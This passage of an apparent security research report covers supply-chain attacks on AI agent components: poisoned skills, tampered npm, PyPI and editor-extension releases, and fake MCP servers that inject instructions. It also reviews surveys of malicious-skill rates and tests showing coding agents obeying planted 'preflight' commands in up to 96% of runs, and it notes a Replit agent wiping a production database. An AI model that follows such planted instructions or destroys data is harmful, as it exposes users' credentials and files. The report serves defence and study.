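PyPI does not review packages by hand before publishing them. It receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and relies on outside researchers who scan uploads and report malware through a dedicated channel. Any logged-in user can also report a project from its page (PyPI, 2024). When enough trusted reporters flag a project, PyPI can quarantine it automatically, which stops people from installing it while staff investigate. In an unrelated attack in early 2026, this system quarantined a tampered package less than four hours after its upload.

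The quick reports in July were therefore not just luck. PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). It also flags new projects whose names resemble existing ones, but this check did not stop either of the attacker's packages from going online.

On paper, skills.sh had stronger automatic checks. Vercel wrote that Claude read all the text files in a skill's folder on its first install and again whenever its files changed. The listed warning signs included encoded text that a skill decodes and runs, which is what the setup document told agents to do. Another was a new skill from an unknown source that reached the top ten without outside publicity, and the Paperclip clones had reached number eight within nine days of the project's creation.

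Snyk's *Securing the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes an outside scan that ran each time someone installed a skill, and claims that its detectors for critical threats caught 90 to 100% of confirmed malicious skills. Snyk argued that scanning had to be automatic because community reporting was too slow. But in this campaign, reports on PyPI led to removal in less than two hours, while the scanners on skills.sh had not got the clones removed after three weeks.

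Vercel hasn't explained the failure in any of these accounts, but there are several possible reasons. Its rule on download commands targeted those with "no explanation", and the attacker had presented this one as an installation step. Vercel may also have changed its reviews after describing them early in the year. By May, a skill stayed listed on skills.sh unless it failed every partner's audit.

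Scanners may have raised warnings that nobody acted on. In April, Snyk had given a genuine Paperclip skill a medium-risk warning because it downloaded and ran code from the project's repository (skills.sh audit of *paperclip-dev*, 2026). A user who saw the same warning on the clone could reasonably have dismissed it as normal for Paperclip.

In June, skills.sh advised users in its *Frequently Asked Questions* to report problems by opening an issue in the skill's GitHub repository. For the clones, that meant writing to the attacker, who could delete the complaint. The site also had a contact page, but its published descriptions mention nothing equivalent to PyPI's direct reporting channel for researchers or PyPI's automatic quarantine.

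Vercel calls skills.sh "a leaderboard, not a registry". The site ranks files stored in other people's GitHub repositories, and those files can change without a new upload. On PyPI, each release gives researchers a new set of files to scan.

The comparison slightly favours PyPI, because its two packages contained the code that stole the credentials, while the skills contained only an instruction to download it. But OSV's public record had listed the attacker's domain as malicious since 13 July, and the same domain appeared in the setup document. Checking skills against that record would have required no judgement about language and could have exposed the whole family almost three weeks before its removal.

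### Removal, and what remained on users' machines

Vercel and GitHub removed the skills, listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report, but users still had to delete installed copies by hand. Zenity Labs warns that other repositories and skill directories may also have copied the instructions. It doesn't report that anyone shut down the attacker's server, so a copy left installed might still have been able to fetch the malware.

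The infostealer deleted its own program file, so the file's absence doesn't prove that a machine is clean. It left marker files that stopped it from running twice. One of them, in the copied Paperclip folder, has a name that ordinary JavaScript build tools also use, so Zenity Labs advises looking for other evidence, such as connections to the attacker's domain in network logs.

Zenity Labs tells users to treat the machine as compromised if the malware ran, and to replace every credential it could reach if they can't rule out that it ran. According to OSV's record, the attacker behind browser-use-headless quickly tested the credentials the package sent back, so some victims may have lost control of their accounts weeks before the skills disappeared.

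## Tampered releases of genuine agent software

Comparing the owner of the Paperclip clones with the genuine account could have exposed the copy. The same check would have found nothing wrong in three attacks in autumn 2026, because the malicious versions appeared under the genuine names of Tensorlake's npm package, Anthropic's Claude Code extension and Microsoft's agent-framework. All three attacks used ordinary code, so no model could have refused to carry them out.

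### Theft at installation: Tensorlake

Tensorlake runs a cloud service for running agents, and the code they write, in isolated environments. Developers connect to it through an npm package called tensorlake, which has about 12,000 downloads a week. On 8 October 2026, version 0.5.144 of the package contained a worm, malware that spreads itself from one victim to the next.

The theft began as soon as someone installed the package, even if they never used it. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), an installation script launched a disguised loader, which then started the main program. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that Tensorlake's isolation made no difference because developers install the package on their own computers and build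 machines, outside the isolated environments.

The worm collected npm and GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, SSH keys, .env files, cryptocurrency wallets and data from messaging apps. It also took the settings and MCP files of Claude, Cursor, Kiro, Windsurf and Zed. It then looked up which packages the victim could publish and released infected versions of them.

The attacker stored their server's address in a contract on the Ethereum blockchain, where the worm looked it up. They could therefore change servers without publishing a new version, so blocking one address would have achieved little. If the worm couldn't reach any server, it could put the encrypted data in a public GitHub repository.

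Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after its publication, and npm then removed it. At an even rate, 12,000 weekly downloads come to about 13 in 11 minutes, and some of those would have been of older versions. The number of malicious downloads may have been higher, because the release remained available between detection and removal. Even a few downloads matter, because a worm can spread from a single victim who publishes their own packages.

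StepSecurity found that someone had pushed the malicious files to the main branch of Tensorlake's repository under a maintainer's name. The first of these changes is dated 1:20 a.m. UTC on 7 October, and the project's own release workflow published the package a day later. These findings don't show how the attacker got write access to the repository.

The malicious files were therefore public for about a day before anyone could install them from npm. A maintainer who read the recent changes could have caught them. A user who inspected the release could have seen that it ran a disguised program at installation. A library for contacting a cloud service rarely needs to run anything at that point. Few users inspect every update, but setting npm to skip installation scripts would have blocked the worm, as it would have blocked the attack on Nx.

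### Deletion triggered by revoking a token

Immediately revoking a stolen token, the usual response, could have caused victims infected through Tensorlake to lose their files. The worm installed a script that repeatedly checked whether GitHub still accepted the stolen token. If GitHub rejected it, the script ran further code from the attacker.

The Hacker News describes that code as likely to start a destructive routine, while Mishcon de Reya describes it as designed to wipe the victim's home directory, which holds the user's documents, projects and settings. Neither describes an actual deletion. Researchers call the feature a hostage token. It gives victims a reason to hesitate, and the attacker can keep using the token while they do.

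The monitor checked only whether the token worked, so it would presumably have reacted the same way if the token had expired or the victim's employer had revoked it from another office. A security team that found a stolen token in a log could have triggered the deletion by revoking it, without ever seeing the infected machine. People therefore need to remove the monitor before they revoke anything, which reverses the order most would follow.

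### The Shai-Hulud worms

Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) places the release in the Shai-Hulud family of npm worms. According to Akamai, a security company, the first of these worms appeared in September 2025. It stole an npm publishing token, listed every package the token gave access to and inserted its code into them, so the victims' own packages spread the worm.

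In May 2026, attackers infected packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, and from companies including Mistral AI. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) describes how they got into TanStack's build system. They used the same GitHub trigger as in the attacks on Nx and Trivy, and planted files in a cache that later builds reused. When the genuine release workflow ran, their code copied a short-lived identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish, so they did not need to steal a publishing token from a developer's machine. The attack affected 84 versions of 42 TanStack packages.

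The malicious TanStack versions carried valid provenance, a signed build record that the tampered Nx releases had lacked. The record was accurate, because TanStack's own workflow had built and published them. The Trusted Publisher system that Nx adopted does not prevent this kind of attack, because someone who gets code into the trusted workflow can publish through it. Nx also requires a person to approve each release, which might have stopped the TanStack attack.

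In August, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a library with roughly 127 million downloads a week, and released a malicious version through the project's own workflow. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, an opinion column, reports that the worm reached more than 1,280 packages within hours. It spread quickly because build machines install packages automatically and often hold publishing tokens. The affected packages together had more than two billion installs a month, but that figure includes clean versions, so it isn't a count of infections.

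As the column argues, provenance verifies where a package came from but not whether its code is safe. It still catches an attacker who, as in the Nx case, has only a stolen token. The Tensorlake worm's two main files had the same names as the August worm's, so its author was either the same attacker or someone reusing the code.

These worms are also built to keep running after the package that brought them in is removed. StepSecurity found that the Tensorlake worm wrote settings files for Claude Code and VS Code into every repository it could reach. The worm ran again when anyone opened one of those projects in either program, so it could infect developers who had never installed the package.

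Miasma, another member of the family, took this method further. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* analyses a change that the worm made to a public library for displaying tables. The change was titled as a routine dependency update and listed GitHub's automation as its author. It added a 4.3 MB program containing an encrypted credential stealer, along with configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and npm. Each of these five files contained the same short command to start the program. Settings for four editors and agents are out of place in a dependency update, which might have alerted a reviewer. In other projects, Miasma used the configuration files of two more package managers. Opening the project in an agent or editor could start the stealer, in most cases after a single request to trust the folder. GitHub's code search ignores files above roughly 384 KB, so a search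 could find the small files but not the stealer. SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories.

Another worm, SANDWORM_MODE, registered a false MCP server with the coding agents on a victim's machine. The attacker's program can therefore run again in later sessions, as Miasma's does. The server can also give the model instructions through its tool descriptions, as in Invariant Labs' experiments. Uninstalling the infected package doesn't remove the server from the agent's list, and the user can find it only by checking that list for a server they don't recognise.

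### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace for code editor extensions distributed a modified copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. In its *Security notice*, Cursor wrote that Anthropic had not developed the malicious version and that "at most 5,000 users were affected".

That figure is an upper limit. Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026) reports that a later version of the notice does not give the number of affected users. *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026) points out that it is also unclear how many of the machines the attacker could have entered.

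The attacker changed only the extension's main file, adding 66 lines before the genuine code. According to *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026), an analysis for the security company Phorion, these lines ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if the user did not open Claude Code or type anything. The extension then worked normally.

To let the attacker log in later, the malicious code added the attacker's key to the list of keys that SSH accepts for an account and tried to turn on the machine's SSH service. It also opened a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could connect back. This would get past most firewalls, which usually block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones.

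A background script retried the connection about every 60 seconds, even after the user closed the editor. The code set this script to start again whenever the machine restarted. It also sent the attacker the machine's name, the user's name and email address, and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, the names alone would let the attacker decide which machines to enter first.

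### Why the backdoor mostly failed

Hall found a mistake in the code for Macs. It checked whether remote login was off, but macOS doesn't show that setting to an ordinary user and prints an error message instead. The code searched the output for the word "off", didn't find it, and therefore never tried to turn the service on. The fault in the Windows code was that it passed its commands to a Unix program that a standard Windows machine lacks.

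Cursor concluded that this step would fail except in "highly unusual circumstances", when someone had started the editor with administrator rights. This is too reassuring. Hall notes that a Mac with remote login already on needed no further change, and that the backdoor would also work if the user turned it on later, which developers who use their computers from another location have good reason to do. Cursor was more cautious in its instructions, telling every affected user to remove the key and the background scripts and to replace any credentials that the machine could reach.

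The attacker's choice of method probably limited the damage as much as the mistakes did. An extension can read the user's files as soon as it runs, so a conventional infostealer could have copied credentials from thousands of developers that morning. This attacker collected only an inventory at first and had to return to do more, but Cursor had the hosting company take the attacker's server offline. Anyone whose machine the attacker had entered before then could still have lost data.

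### Which versions, and which marketplace

The first reports disagreed about which versions were malicious and where they had appeared.

| Source | Malicious versions | Where users could get them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor's first notice | 2.1.313 | Cursor's marketplace |
| Cursor's revised notice | 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 | Cursor's marketplace |
| Hall, for Phorion | 2.1.313 | Cursor's marketplace |
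| OpenSourceMalware | 2.1.313 | Open VSX |

Cursor's revised list is the safest to follow, since Cursor could examine its own marketplace and had no reason to add a harmless version. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) also lists both version numbers. A company that searched its machines only for 2.1.313, as the first warnings advised, should search again for both.

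The evidence that the tampered extension was on Open VSX is weak. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) states that its sample came from there, but also says that the origin of the folder it analysed "is not established". Help Net Security first wrote that Phorion had found the extension on Open VSX, but Hall's report names Cursor's marketplace. Help Net Security later added that Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed that the Open VSX version had been compromised.

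According to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*, Open VSX became the default source for Cursor's marketplace in June 2025, so a researcher could easily have mistaken a file from one for a file from the other. Users of other editors that rely on Open VSX were probably not exposed.

Hall also reports that version 2.1.313 disappeared from npm and Microsoft's marketplace. That was probably a precaution. Microsoft published its own analysis, *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), and Mynavi News reports that Microsoft found no malicious copy in either place.

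### How the attacker published it, and what a user could see

Nobody has publicly explained how the attacker got the modified extension into the marketplace. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* reports that Anthropic said its systems and employees' laptops were not compromised, and that Cursor has not explained the intrusion. According to the Russian report on the attack, the attacker used access to Cursor's marketplace and published under Anthropic's verified account.

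Cursor's response also suggests that the attacker got in through Cursor's own systems. Cursor shut down the whole marketplace, replaced its own keys and rebuilt the service before reopening it. These steps make most sense if it suspected its own systems, though a company might also take them as a precaution. If the attacker did get in through Cursor, Anthropic could not have prevented the release from its side.

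Users had little chance of noticing anything wrong before installation, because the name and publisher were correct and many users would have received the new version as an automatic update. Sharma told Help Net Security that "checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real". He argued that monitoring software should detect when a coding extension adds SSH keys, since it has no reason to do so. Phorion's specialists first noticed the attack through suspicious activity on users' machines.

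The clearest sign of infection was a new entry labelled "svc-telemetry" in the user's list of SSH keys. Cursor published a check that searches for this label and reports the machine as unaffected if the label is missing. Hall recommends also looking for the key's fingerprint, which is a better test because an attacker can change the label without changing the key. On a Mac, the malware also added a start-up item with a name resembling one of Apple's. Updating to the clean version, 2.1.314, did not remove the key or the background scripts.

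### Code that ran whenever Python started: agent-framework

On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, of the PyPI package for Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents. StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket detected the releases, and Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* draws on their analyses. OX counted 192,534 downloads of the package a month.

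Each time Python starts, it reads any .pth files in the folder that holds installed packages. These files usually tell Python where to find more code, but they can also run code themselves. The malicious releases added a .pth file that ran the stealer whenever any program in that environment started Python, including programs that had nothing to do with agents.

Skipping installation scripts, as npm allows, would not have helped, because the installation only had to put a file in place. Uninstalling the malicious version with pip, Python's package installer, could run the stealer again, because pip is itself a Python program. StepSecurity therefore advised people to isolate the machine before running Python or pip.

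The stealer collected environment variables whose names suggested credentials, and looked for more in up to 300 other running processes. It copied .env files and the saved logins for Microsoft's Azure cloud, pip, npm, Git, Docker and Hugging Face. It then compressed everything and sent it in a single request to a public web service. The framework still worked because both releases relied on Microsoft's genuine core package.

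The stealer also tried to obtain new credentials. Many companies no longer store cloud passwords on their build machines. Instead, the cloud provider recognises the machine and issues a short-lived token. This protects against someone who copies files, but any program on the machine can request a token. StepSecurity found code in the stealer that requested such tokens from Azure and automated build systems, but no confirmation that any request had succeeded.

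Replacing every stored password would therefore not be enough, because it wouldn't cancel tokens the cloud provider had already issued. StepSecurity also advised teams to review which machines and workflows may request tokens, and what those tokens allow.

### A second release after the first quarantine

PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1, which stopped people from installing it, but the attacker still had publishing access and uploaded 1.26.2. A developer who read a warning about 1.26.1 and moved to the newest release could have installed the malware again.

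The attacker hid the code better in the second release. They restored Microsoft's original version of the file that Python runs when a program loads the package, and moved the startup code to a new file whose name suggested diagnostics. Someone who compared only the familiar files with version 1.26.0 would have found them unchanged. The second release also requested identity tokens from GitHub's build system, which the first had not done.

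None of the three companies explains in its report how the attacker obtained publishing rights. The attacker could have stolen a token, taken over a maintainer's account or got into Microsoft's release process, and each would need a different fix. Until Microsoft identifies the cause, the clean version 1.26.0 remains the safest choice.

Users had few signs of tampering, since the package came from Microsoft's own project and the framework behaved as expected. Before installing it, a user could have listed the files in the release and seen a .pth file, which few packages need. After installation, the signs were that file in Python's package folder and a connection to an unfamiliar web service each time Python started.

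## What the cases share and how common poisoned components are

Between July 2025 and November 2026, ten attacks reached users through agents' components or through the agents' own software.

| Attack | Component | Way in | Payload | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Editor extension | Stolen build token | Text and code | Extension starts |
| Nx, August 2025 | npm package | Stolen publishing token | Text and code | Installation |
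| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | MCP server | Copy of a genuine project, altered after two days | Code | Each email sent |
| ClawHavoc, January to February 2026 | Skills | New uploads under plausible names | Mostly text that fetches malware | User or agent follows a false prerequisite |
| Trivy, February 2026 | Editor extension | Stolen publishing tokens | Text and code | Developer opens a project |
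| Paperclip clones, July 2026 | Skills | Copies of genuine skills, altered after six days | Text and code | Agent follows the setup document or runs the copied project |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads, disclosed October 2026 | Instruction file | Unknown, possibly a web page | Text that installs a malicious package | Agent starts in the folder |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | npm package | Files pushed under a maintainer's name | Code | Installation |
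| Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | Editor extension | Unexplained | Code | Editor loads the extension |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | PyPI package | Unexplained | Code | Python starts |

The outcomes are less certain than the methods, because few victims have come forward.

| Attack | Harm sought | Harm confirmed | Malicious release to removal | Who noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
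| Amazon Q | Deletion of files and cloud resources | None | About a week | 404 Media published the first account |
| Nx | Credential theft | Credentials uploaded to public repositories | Four hours | A user |
| postmark-mcp | Copies of emails | No victim identified | Eight days | Koi |
| ClawHavoc | Theft of passwords, wallets and keys | Infections not counted | Unknown for most skills | Koi Security and others |
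| Trivy | Credential theft | None | About a day at most | Socket |
| Paperclip clones | Credential theft | Victims not counted | 22 days | Zenity Labs |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Running a malicious package | None, stopped in time | Unknown | Forever Security |
| Tensorlake | Credential theft, with a threat of deletion | None reported | Unknown, but detected after 11 minutes | Security researchers |
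| Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace | Remote access | At most 5,000 users affected, no theft reported | 11 hours | Phorion |
| agent-framework | Credential theft | None reported | Unknown | StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket |

### Theft and deletion

Six of the ten attackers targeted credentials directly. Stolen keys can be used or sold, while deleting a stranger's files earns an attacker nothing. Two more attackers sought related information. The emails that postmark-mcp copied could contain password reset links, and the Claude Code backdoor sent its operator the names of likely credentials to collect later.

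The Amazon Q prompt contained instructions to wipe data, and researchers expected the Tensorlake worm to start a wipe if the victim revoked a stolen token. Nobody has reported losing a file in either case. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes how, with no attacker involved, a coding agent from the software company Replit wiped a production database holding more than 1,200 executive records.

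The only confirmed credential theft is the one from Nx's users, but many others may have gone unnoticed, because a copied key keeps working for its owner. People notice and complain when their files vanish, so the lack of reports means there were probably few or no deletions.

Five of the ten attacks depended mainly on a model or a person following written instructions: Amazon Q, ClawHavoc, Trivy, the Paperclip clones and the planted AGENTS.md. The other five would have worked even if the model had refused every suspicious request. Nx is one of these because ordinary code collected and uploaded the credentials.

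### Only the attacks that somebody caught

Security companies discovered most of the ten attacks. These companies watch public registries and their customers' computers, so they are much less likely to see a poisoned skill that a few colleagues share privately, or a server that steals from one chosen target.

The removal times are biased in the same way, because a malicious component that is still online has no removal time. The typical malicious component may therefore stay online longer than these figures suggest. The ClawHub skill omnicogg, for example, stayed up for about three months even though a researcher publicly described it after 19 days.

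Surveying a whole collection avoids some of the bias that comes from starting with a complaint or a suspicious machine. Estimates of how common poisoned components are still range from about 0.1% to more than 10%.

### Surveys that confirmed malice

For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills in public GitHub repositories. They searched each skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading credentials or downloading and running a script, and had a language model look for hidden or overriding instructions. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the skills.

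The researchers then ran every candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake API and SSH keys and recorded what it did. Two researchers separately examined the 762 that did something suspicious, and counted a skill as malicious only if both judged the harm deliberate. They confirmed 157, or 0.16%.

The confirmed rate is a minimum. When the researchers re-examined a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates, they found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. The same share of all unconfirmed candidates would add about 80 skills and raise the rate to roughly 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the re-examined candidates contained triggers that had not fired within the 60-second limit. If all candidates with such triggers were hostile, the rate would exceed 4%. The true rate is probably much closer to the lower end, because most of the skills that acted suspiciously but were not confirmed were harmless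 tools such as credential managers.

One publisher accounts for 85 of the 157 malicious skills. Each of its skills imitated a different brand and told users their credentials were safe while installing a script from the attacker's server. Without this publisher the rate would be 0.07%, so a single prolific attacker can double the rate found in a survey this large.

Several of the other skills used methods also seen in the ten attacks. An email skill instructed the agent to blind-copy messages to a fixed address and not to mention it. The postmark-mcp attack stole email the same way, but with code instead of an instruction. Another skill sent all of Claude's requests through the attacker's server. A third was a copy of a genuine skill with three added lines that uploaded the user's files.

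Registry maintainers removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. The removals support the classification only weakly, since a cautious maintainer would also remove a doubtful skill.

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, searched about 134,000 skills on LobeHub, skills.sh and ClawHub for malicious ones. They reasoned that a hostile instruction can succeed only if it draws a model's attention, the numerical weight that the model gives to each part of its input. They therefore used a small model to rank the passages of each skill by the attention they drew, and a larger model to judge only the top few, which reduced the computation enough to scan whole marketplaces.

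Human reviewers checked 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious, about 0.1% of all skills scanned. Another 80 were offensive tools that did not attack their own user, and including them would raise the rate to 0.16%. The paper reports 83% precision, but 131 is only 36% of 359, so the 83% must have a different base. The count is probably low because the researchers set a high threshold for raising an alarm and looked mainly for hostile instructions rather than malicious code.

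### Careless skills and hostile ones

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the narrower question of how many skills expose credentials, on purpose or by mistake. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that skillsmp.com had listed by 12 February 2026. They filtered the sample by keywords and code analysis, then ran the remaining skills in a sandbox with fake credentials. Three reviewers sorted the results.

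Of the skills sampled, 520 (3.1%) had leaks. Carelessness caused 437 of these, and malice caused 83, or 0.5% of the sample. The most common mistake was a leftover debugging line that printed a credential. In an ordinary program, that output might appear only on the developer's screen, but an agent passes it to the model, so someone who can question the agent may be able to get the credential.

The later study found a higher malicious share than expected. In January, Liu and colleagues confirmed 136 malicious skills among 73,193 on the same site, or 0.19%. The later study looked only for credential leaks, so it should have found a smaller share. Chance can't explain the gap, since sampling error would put the later rate between about 0.4% and 0.6%. Attackers may have uploaded more malicious skills in between, or the later tests may have drawn out more bad behaviour because people interacted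 with each skill over several turns. The later sample also included skills that were no longer active. The two research teams overlap heavily, so the studies don't independently confirm each other.

### What Snyk's 13.4% counts

In its ToxicSkills study, Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills as of 5 February and reported that 534 of them (13.4%) had at least one critical security issue. The critical categories were prompt injection (hidden or deceptive instructions), malicious code and suspicious downloads. The scanner flagged 10.9% of ClawHub's skills for suspicious downloads, 5.3% for malicious code and 2.6% for prompt injection. A download could count as suspicious because it came from an unknown domain or an unfamiliar GitHub user, so an honest newcomer's program could be flagged too.

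Snyk's reviewers confirmed 76 skills, or 1.9%, as malicious. The study's headline gives a figure of 1,467 "malicious payloads", but that is the number of skills with a security flaw of any severity, including API keys that developers had left in by accident.

Snyk describes its sample in one place as ClawHub and skills.sh and in another as ClawHub alone. *Technical Report* (2026), which also reports 76 confirmed skills, describes the sample more fully as everything available on ClawHub plus the 100 most used skills on skills.sh.

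Snyk also warned that anyone who had installed a skill in the past month faced a 13% chance that it had a critical flaw. This would be true only if people chose skills at random. Snyk's scanner found no critical issues in the skills.sh top 100.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Survey | Collection | What it counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Etteib and colleagues | About 134,000 skills on three marketplaces, 2026 | Malicious, confirmed by people | 0.1% |
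| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills on two indexes, January 2026 | Malicious, confirmed by running them and by people | 0.16% |
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 skills from one index, February 2026 | Deliberate credential leaks | 0.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same | All credential leaks | 3.1% |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills, almost all on ClawHub, February 2026 | Malicious, confirmed by people | 1.9% |
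| Snyk | The same | Critical issue reported by a scanner | 13.4% |
| Koi Security | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub, 1 February 2026 | Malicious, according to its audit | 12% |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from comparing the suspected rate in one survey with the confirmed rate in another. Liu and colleagues had a suspected rate of 4.4% and Snyk had 13.4%, a threefold difference. Confirmation cut the first rate by a factor of 27 and the second by a factor of seven, so Snyk's confirmed rate is still twelve times as high.

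Most of the remaining difference in rates comes from where and when the skills were collected. ClawHub takes direct uploads, and in early February the ClawHavoc attackers were uploading hundreds of skills to it. The index sites gather any skills they find in public repositories, whether or not anyone uses them, and Liu and colleagues took their snapshot in January, when ClawHavoc had barely begun. ClawHub's own rate later fell. By June, after months of screening, its scanner had rated 206 skills malicious, or 0.3% of those scanned.

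Other counts fit this pattern. The blog Live in the Future reports that the antivirus company ESET found over 3,000 malicious skills among nearly 900,000 unique ones, also about 0.3%. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, classified 49 (1.9%) as likely malicious. Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, puts the share on ClawHub at about 5%, but that figure includes skills it calls "grey-area dangerous".

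The surveys of ClawHub still disagree. Koi Security called 12% of skills malicious and Snyk confirmed only 1.9%, or 76 skills, though the two figures are four days apart. ClawHub had begun removing skills by then, but *Technical Report* says the 76 came from a historical copy of the registry, so removals may not explain the gap. Snyk mentions human review of "hundreds of skills", and its reviewers may not have examined all 534 that the scanner marked as critical. If they didn't, many of the skills that Koi Security called malicious may be among those 534, and 76 would be too low.

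Totals also depend on whether copies are counted separately. Chen and colleagues traced one malicious payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names. A survey of unique skills would count far fewer cases there than an index that lists every copy.

Some published rates are wrong. Intelligibberish's *OpenClaw's Supply Chain Collapse* (2026) describes Antiy's count of 1,184 malicious packages as "roughly one in five skills". The same article puts the registry at more than 10,700 skills, so the share would be about 11% even if none of the 1,184 had been removed. Other counts come without a total. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) repeats a count from the security company Acronis but doesn't give the number of skills Acronis examined.

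Koi Security, Snyk, Straiker, ESET and Acronis all sell security products, while the studies by Etteib, Liu, Chen and their colleagues come mainly from universities. Commercial interest may well have influenced Snyk's headline, but it doesn't explain the whole difference, because ESET's rate is close to the academic ones.

A user's chance of installing a poisoned skill depends on which skills they find and choose, so none of these percentages measures it. The Paperclip clones were among the trending skills on skills.sh, even though they were a handful of entries in a very large collection and would hardly have changed any survey's result.

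### Instructions and code in OX Security's figures

For its *Plug and Pray* report, OX Security analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the report doesn't give the number OX flagged, so the total can't be used to calculate how common poisoned components are.

| What OX found | MCP servers | Skills |
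| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |
| Instructions to send data out | Not given | 44% |

The 22% and 16% are shares of flagged MCP servers, not of all servers. The article doesn't give the base for skills, but it is presumably flagged skills, since the article compares the two sets directly. Even if no server fell into both categories, the two shares total only 38%, so OX must have flagged most of the servers for some other reason.

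Malicious skills do contain harmful code, despite the 0% for skills. Skills have no installation step of their own, so their scripts normally run only when the agent runs them. Snyk found malicious code in all 76 of its confirmed skills and prompt injection in 91% of them. Liu and colleagues found that 84.2% of the harmful features in their 157 skills were in SKILL.md, but the most common feature was an instruction to download and run a script. The same line of text can therefore count as an instruction in one survey and as code in another. In most malicious skills, the text gets the agent to run the harmful code.

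OX Security (2026) could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, against 93% of npm packages. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where outsiders can't check the code. OX reports a further figure of 82% for servers that were "malicious in their first observed version". This must again be a share of some flagged or confirmed group, since more than four-fifths of all MCP servers can't be malicious. OX sells a platform that tracks companies' agents and their MCP connections, so it has an interest in showing that older methods of checking software fall short.

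Two other surveys of MCP servers measure risk, so they do not show what share of servers is malicious. Mitchell (2026), in *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*, reports that 36% of 33,563 scanned server builds matched a rule for priority review, but stresses that these were not confirmed vulnerabilities. Help Net Security describes a Noma Security study that counted the capabilities of popular servers, such as running code or changing data. Legitimate servers may need these capabilities too.

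OX's 82% also suggests that the ten attacks are not typical. In six of them, the attacker tampered with genuine software under its real name, and in two more the component was clean at first. If OX is right, most malicious MCP servers were never clean. Some of the difference may arise because a server that turned malicious before OX began looking in July would count as malicious from the start. But takeovers of well-known products also attract far more attention than new, obscure servers that were always malicious.

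## How often agents carry out malicious instructions

Five of those ten attacks relied mainly on hostile instructions, and a model that recognised and refused such instructions could have stopped those five wholly or in part. In tests published in 2026, agents went along with between zero and about 96% of attacks, depending on the model, the program around it and the wording of the instruction.

### A required set-up step in 2,826 skills

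The highest rates come from Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. They tested Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, two agents that engineers use at Transurban, a toll-road company that took part in the study. They took 471 commands from a public collection of real attack techniques that security teams use to test their defences. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, producing 2,826 skills. Each skill presented its command as a "preflight" check that the agent had to complete before starting work.

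The researchers then asked the agent to build a simple web app in a folder containing one of these skills. They approved all its actions in advance and stopped it after 120 seconds. An attack counted as successful if the agent said it would run the command or confirmed that it had. Three small language models classified each transcript by vote and had to quote the line that justified any finding of success. The researchers also added a rule to catch explicit promises that the vote missed, so they report two figures for each agent.

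Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, complied with malicious instructions in 95.5% of runs by the vote alone and 96.1% with the rule. Qwen Code, running Qwen3-Coder-Plus, complied in 71.6% and 74.0% of runs, respectively.

The Qwen figure is less certain, because the three judging models agreed about Qwen Code no more often than chance would produce. Individually, they put its rate at 22%, 72% and 95%. Qwen Code often mentioned the preflight step and then started coding without saying whether it would run the command. One researcher labelled 180 of these disputed transcripts without seeing the models' votes. Those labels gave an overall rate of about 71%, so the published range is reasonable.

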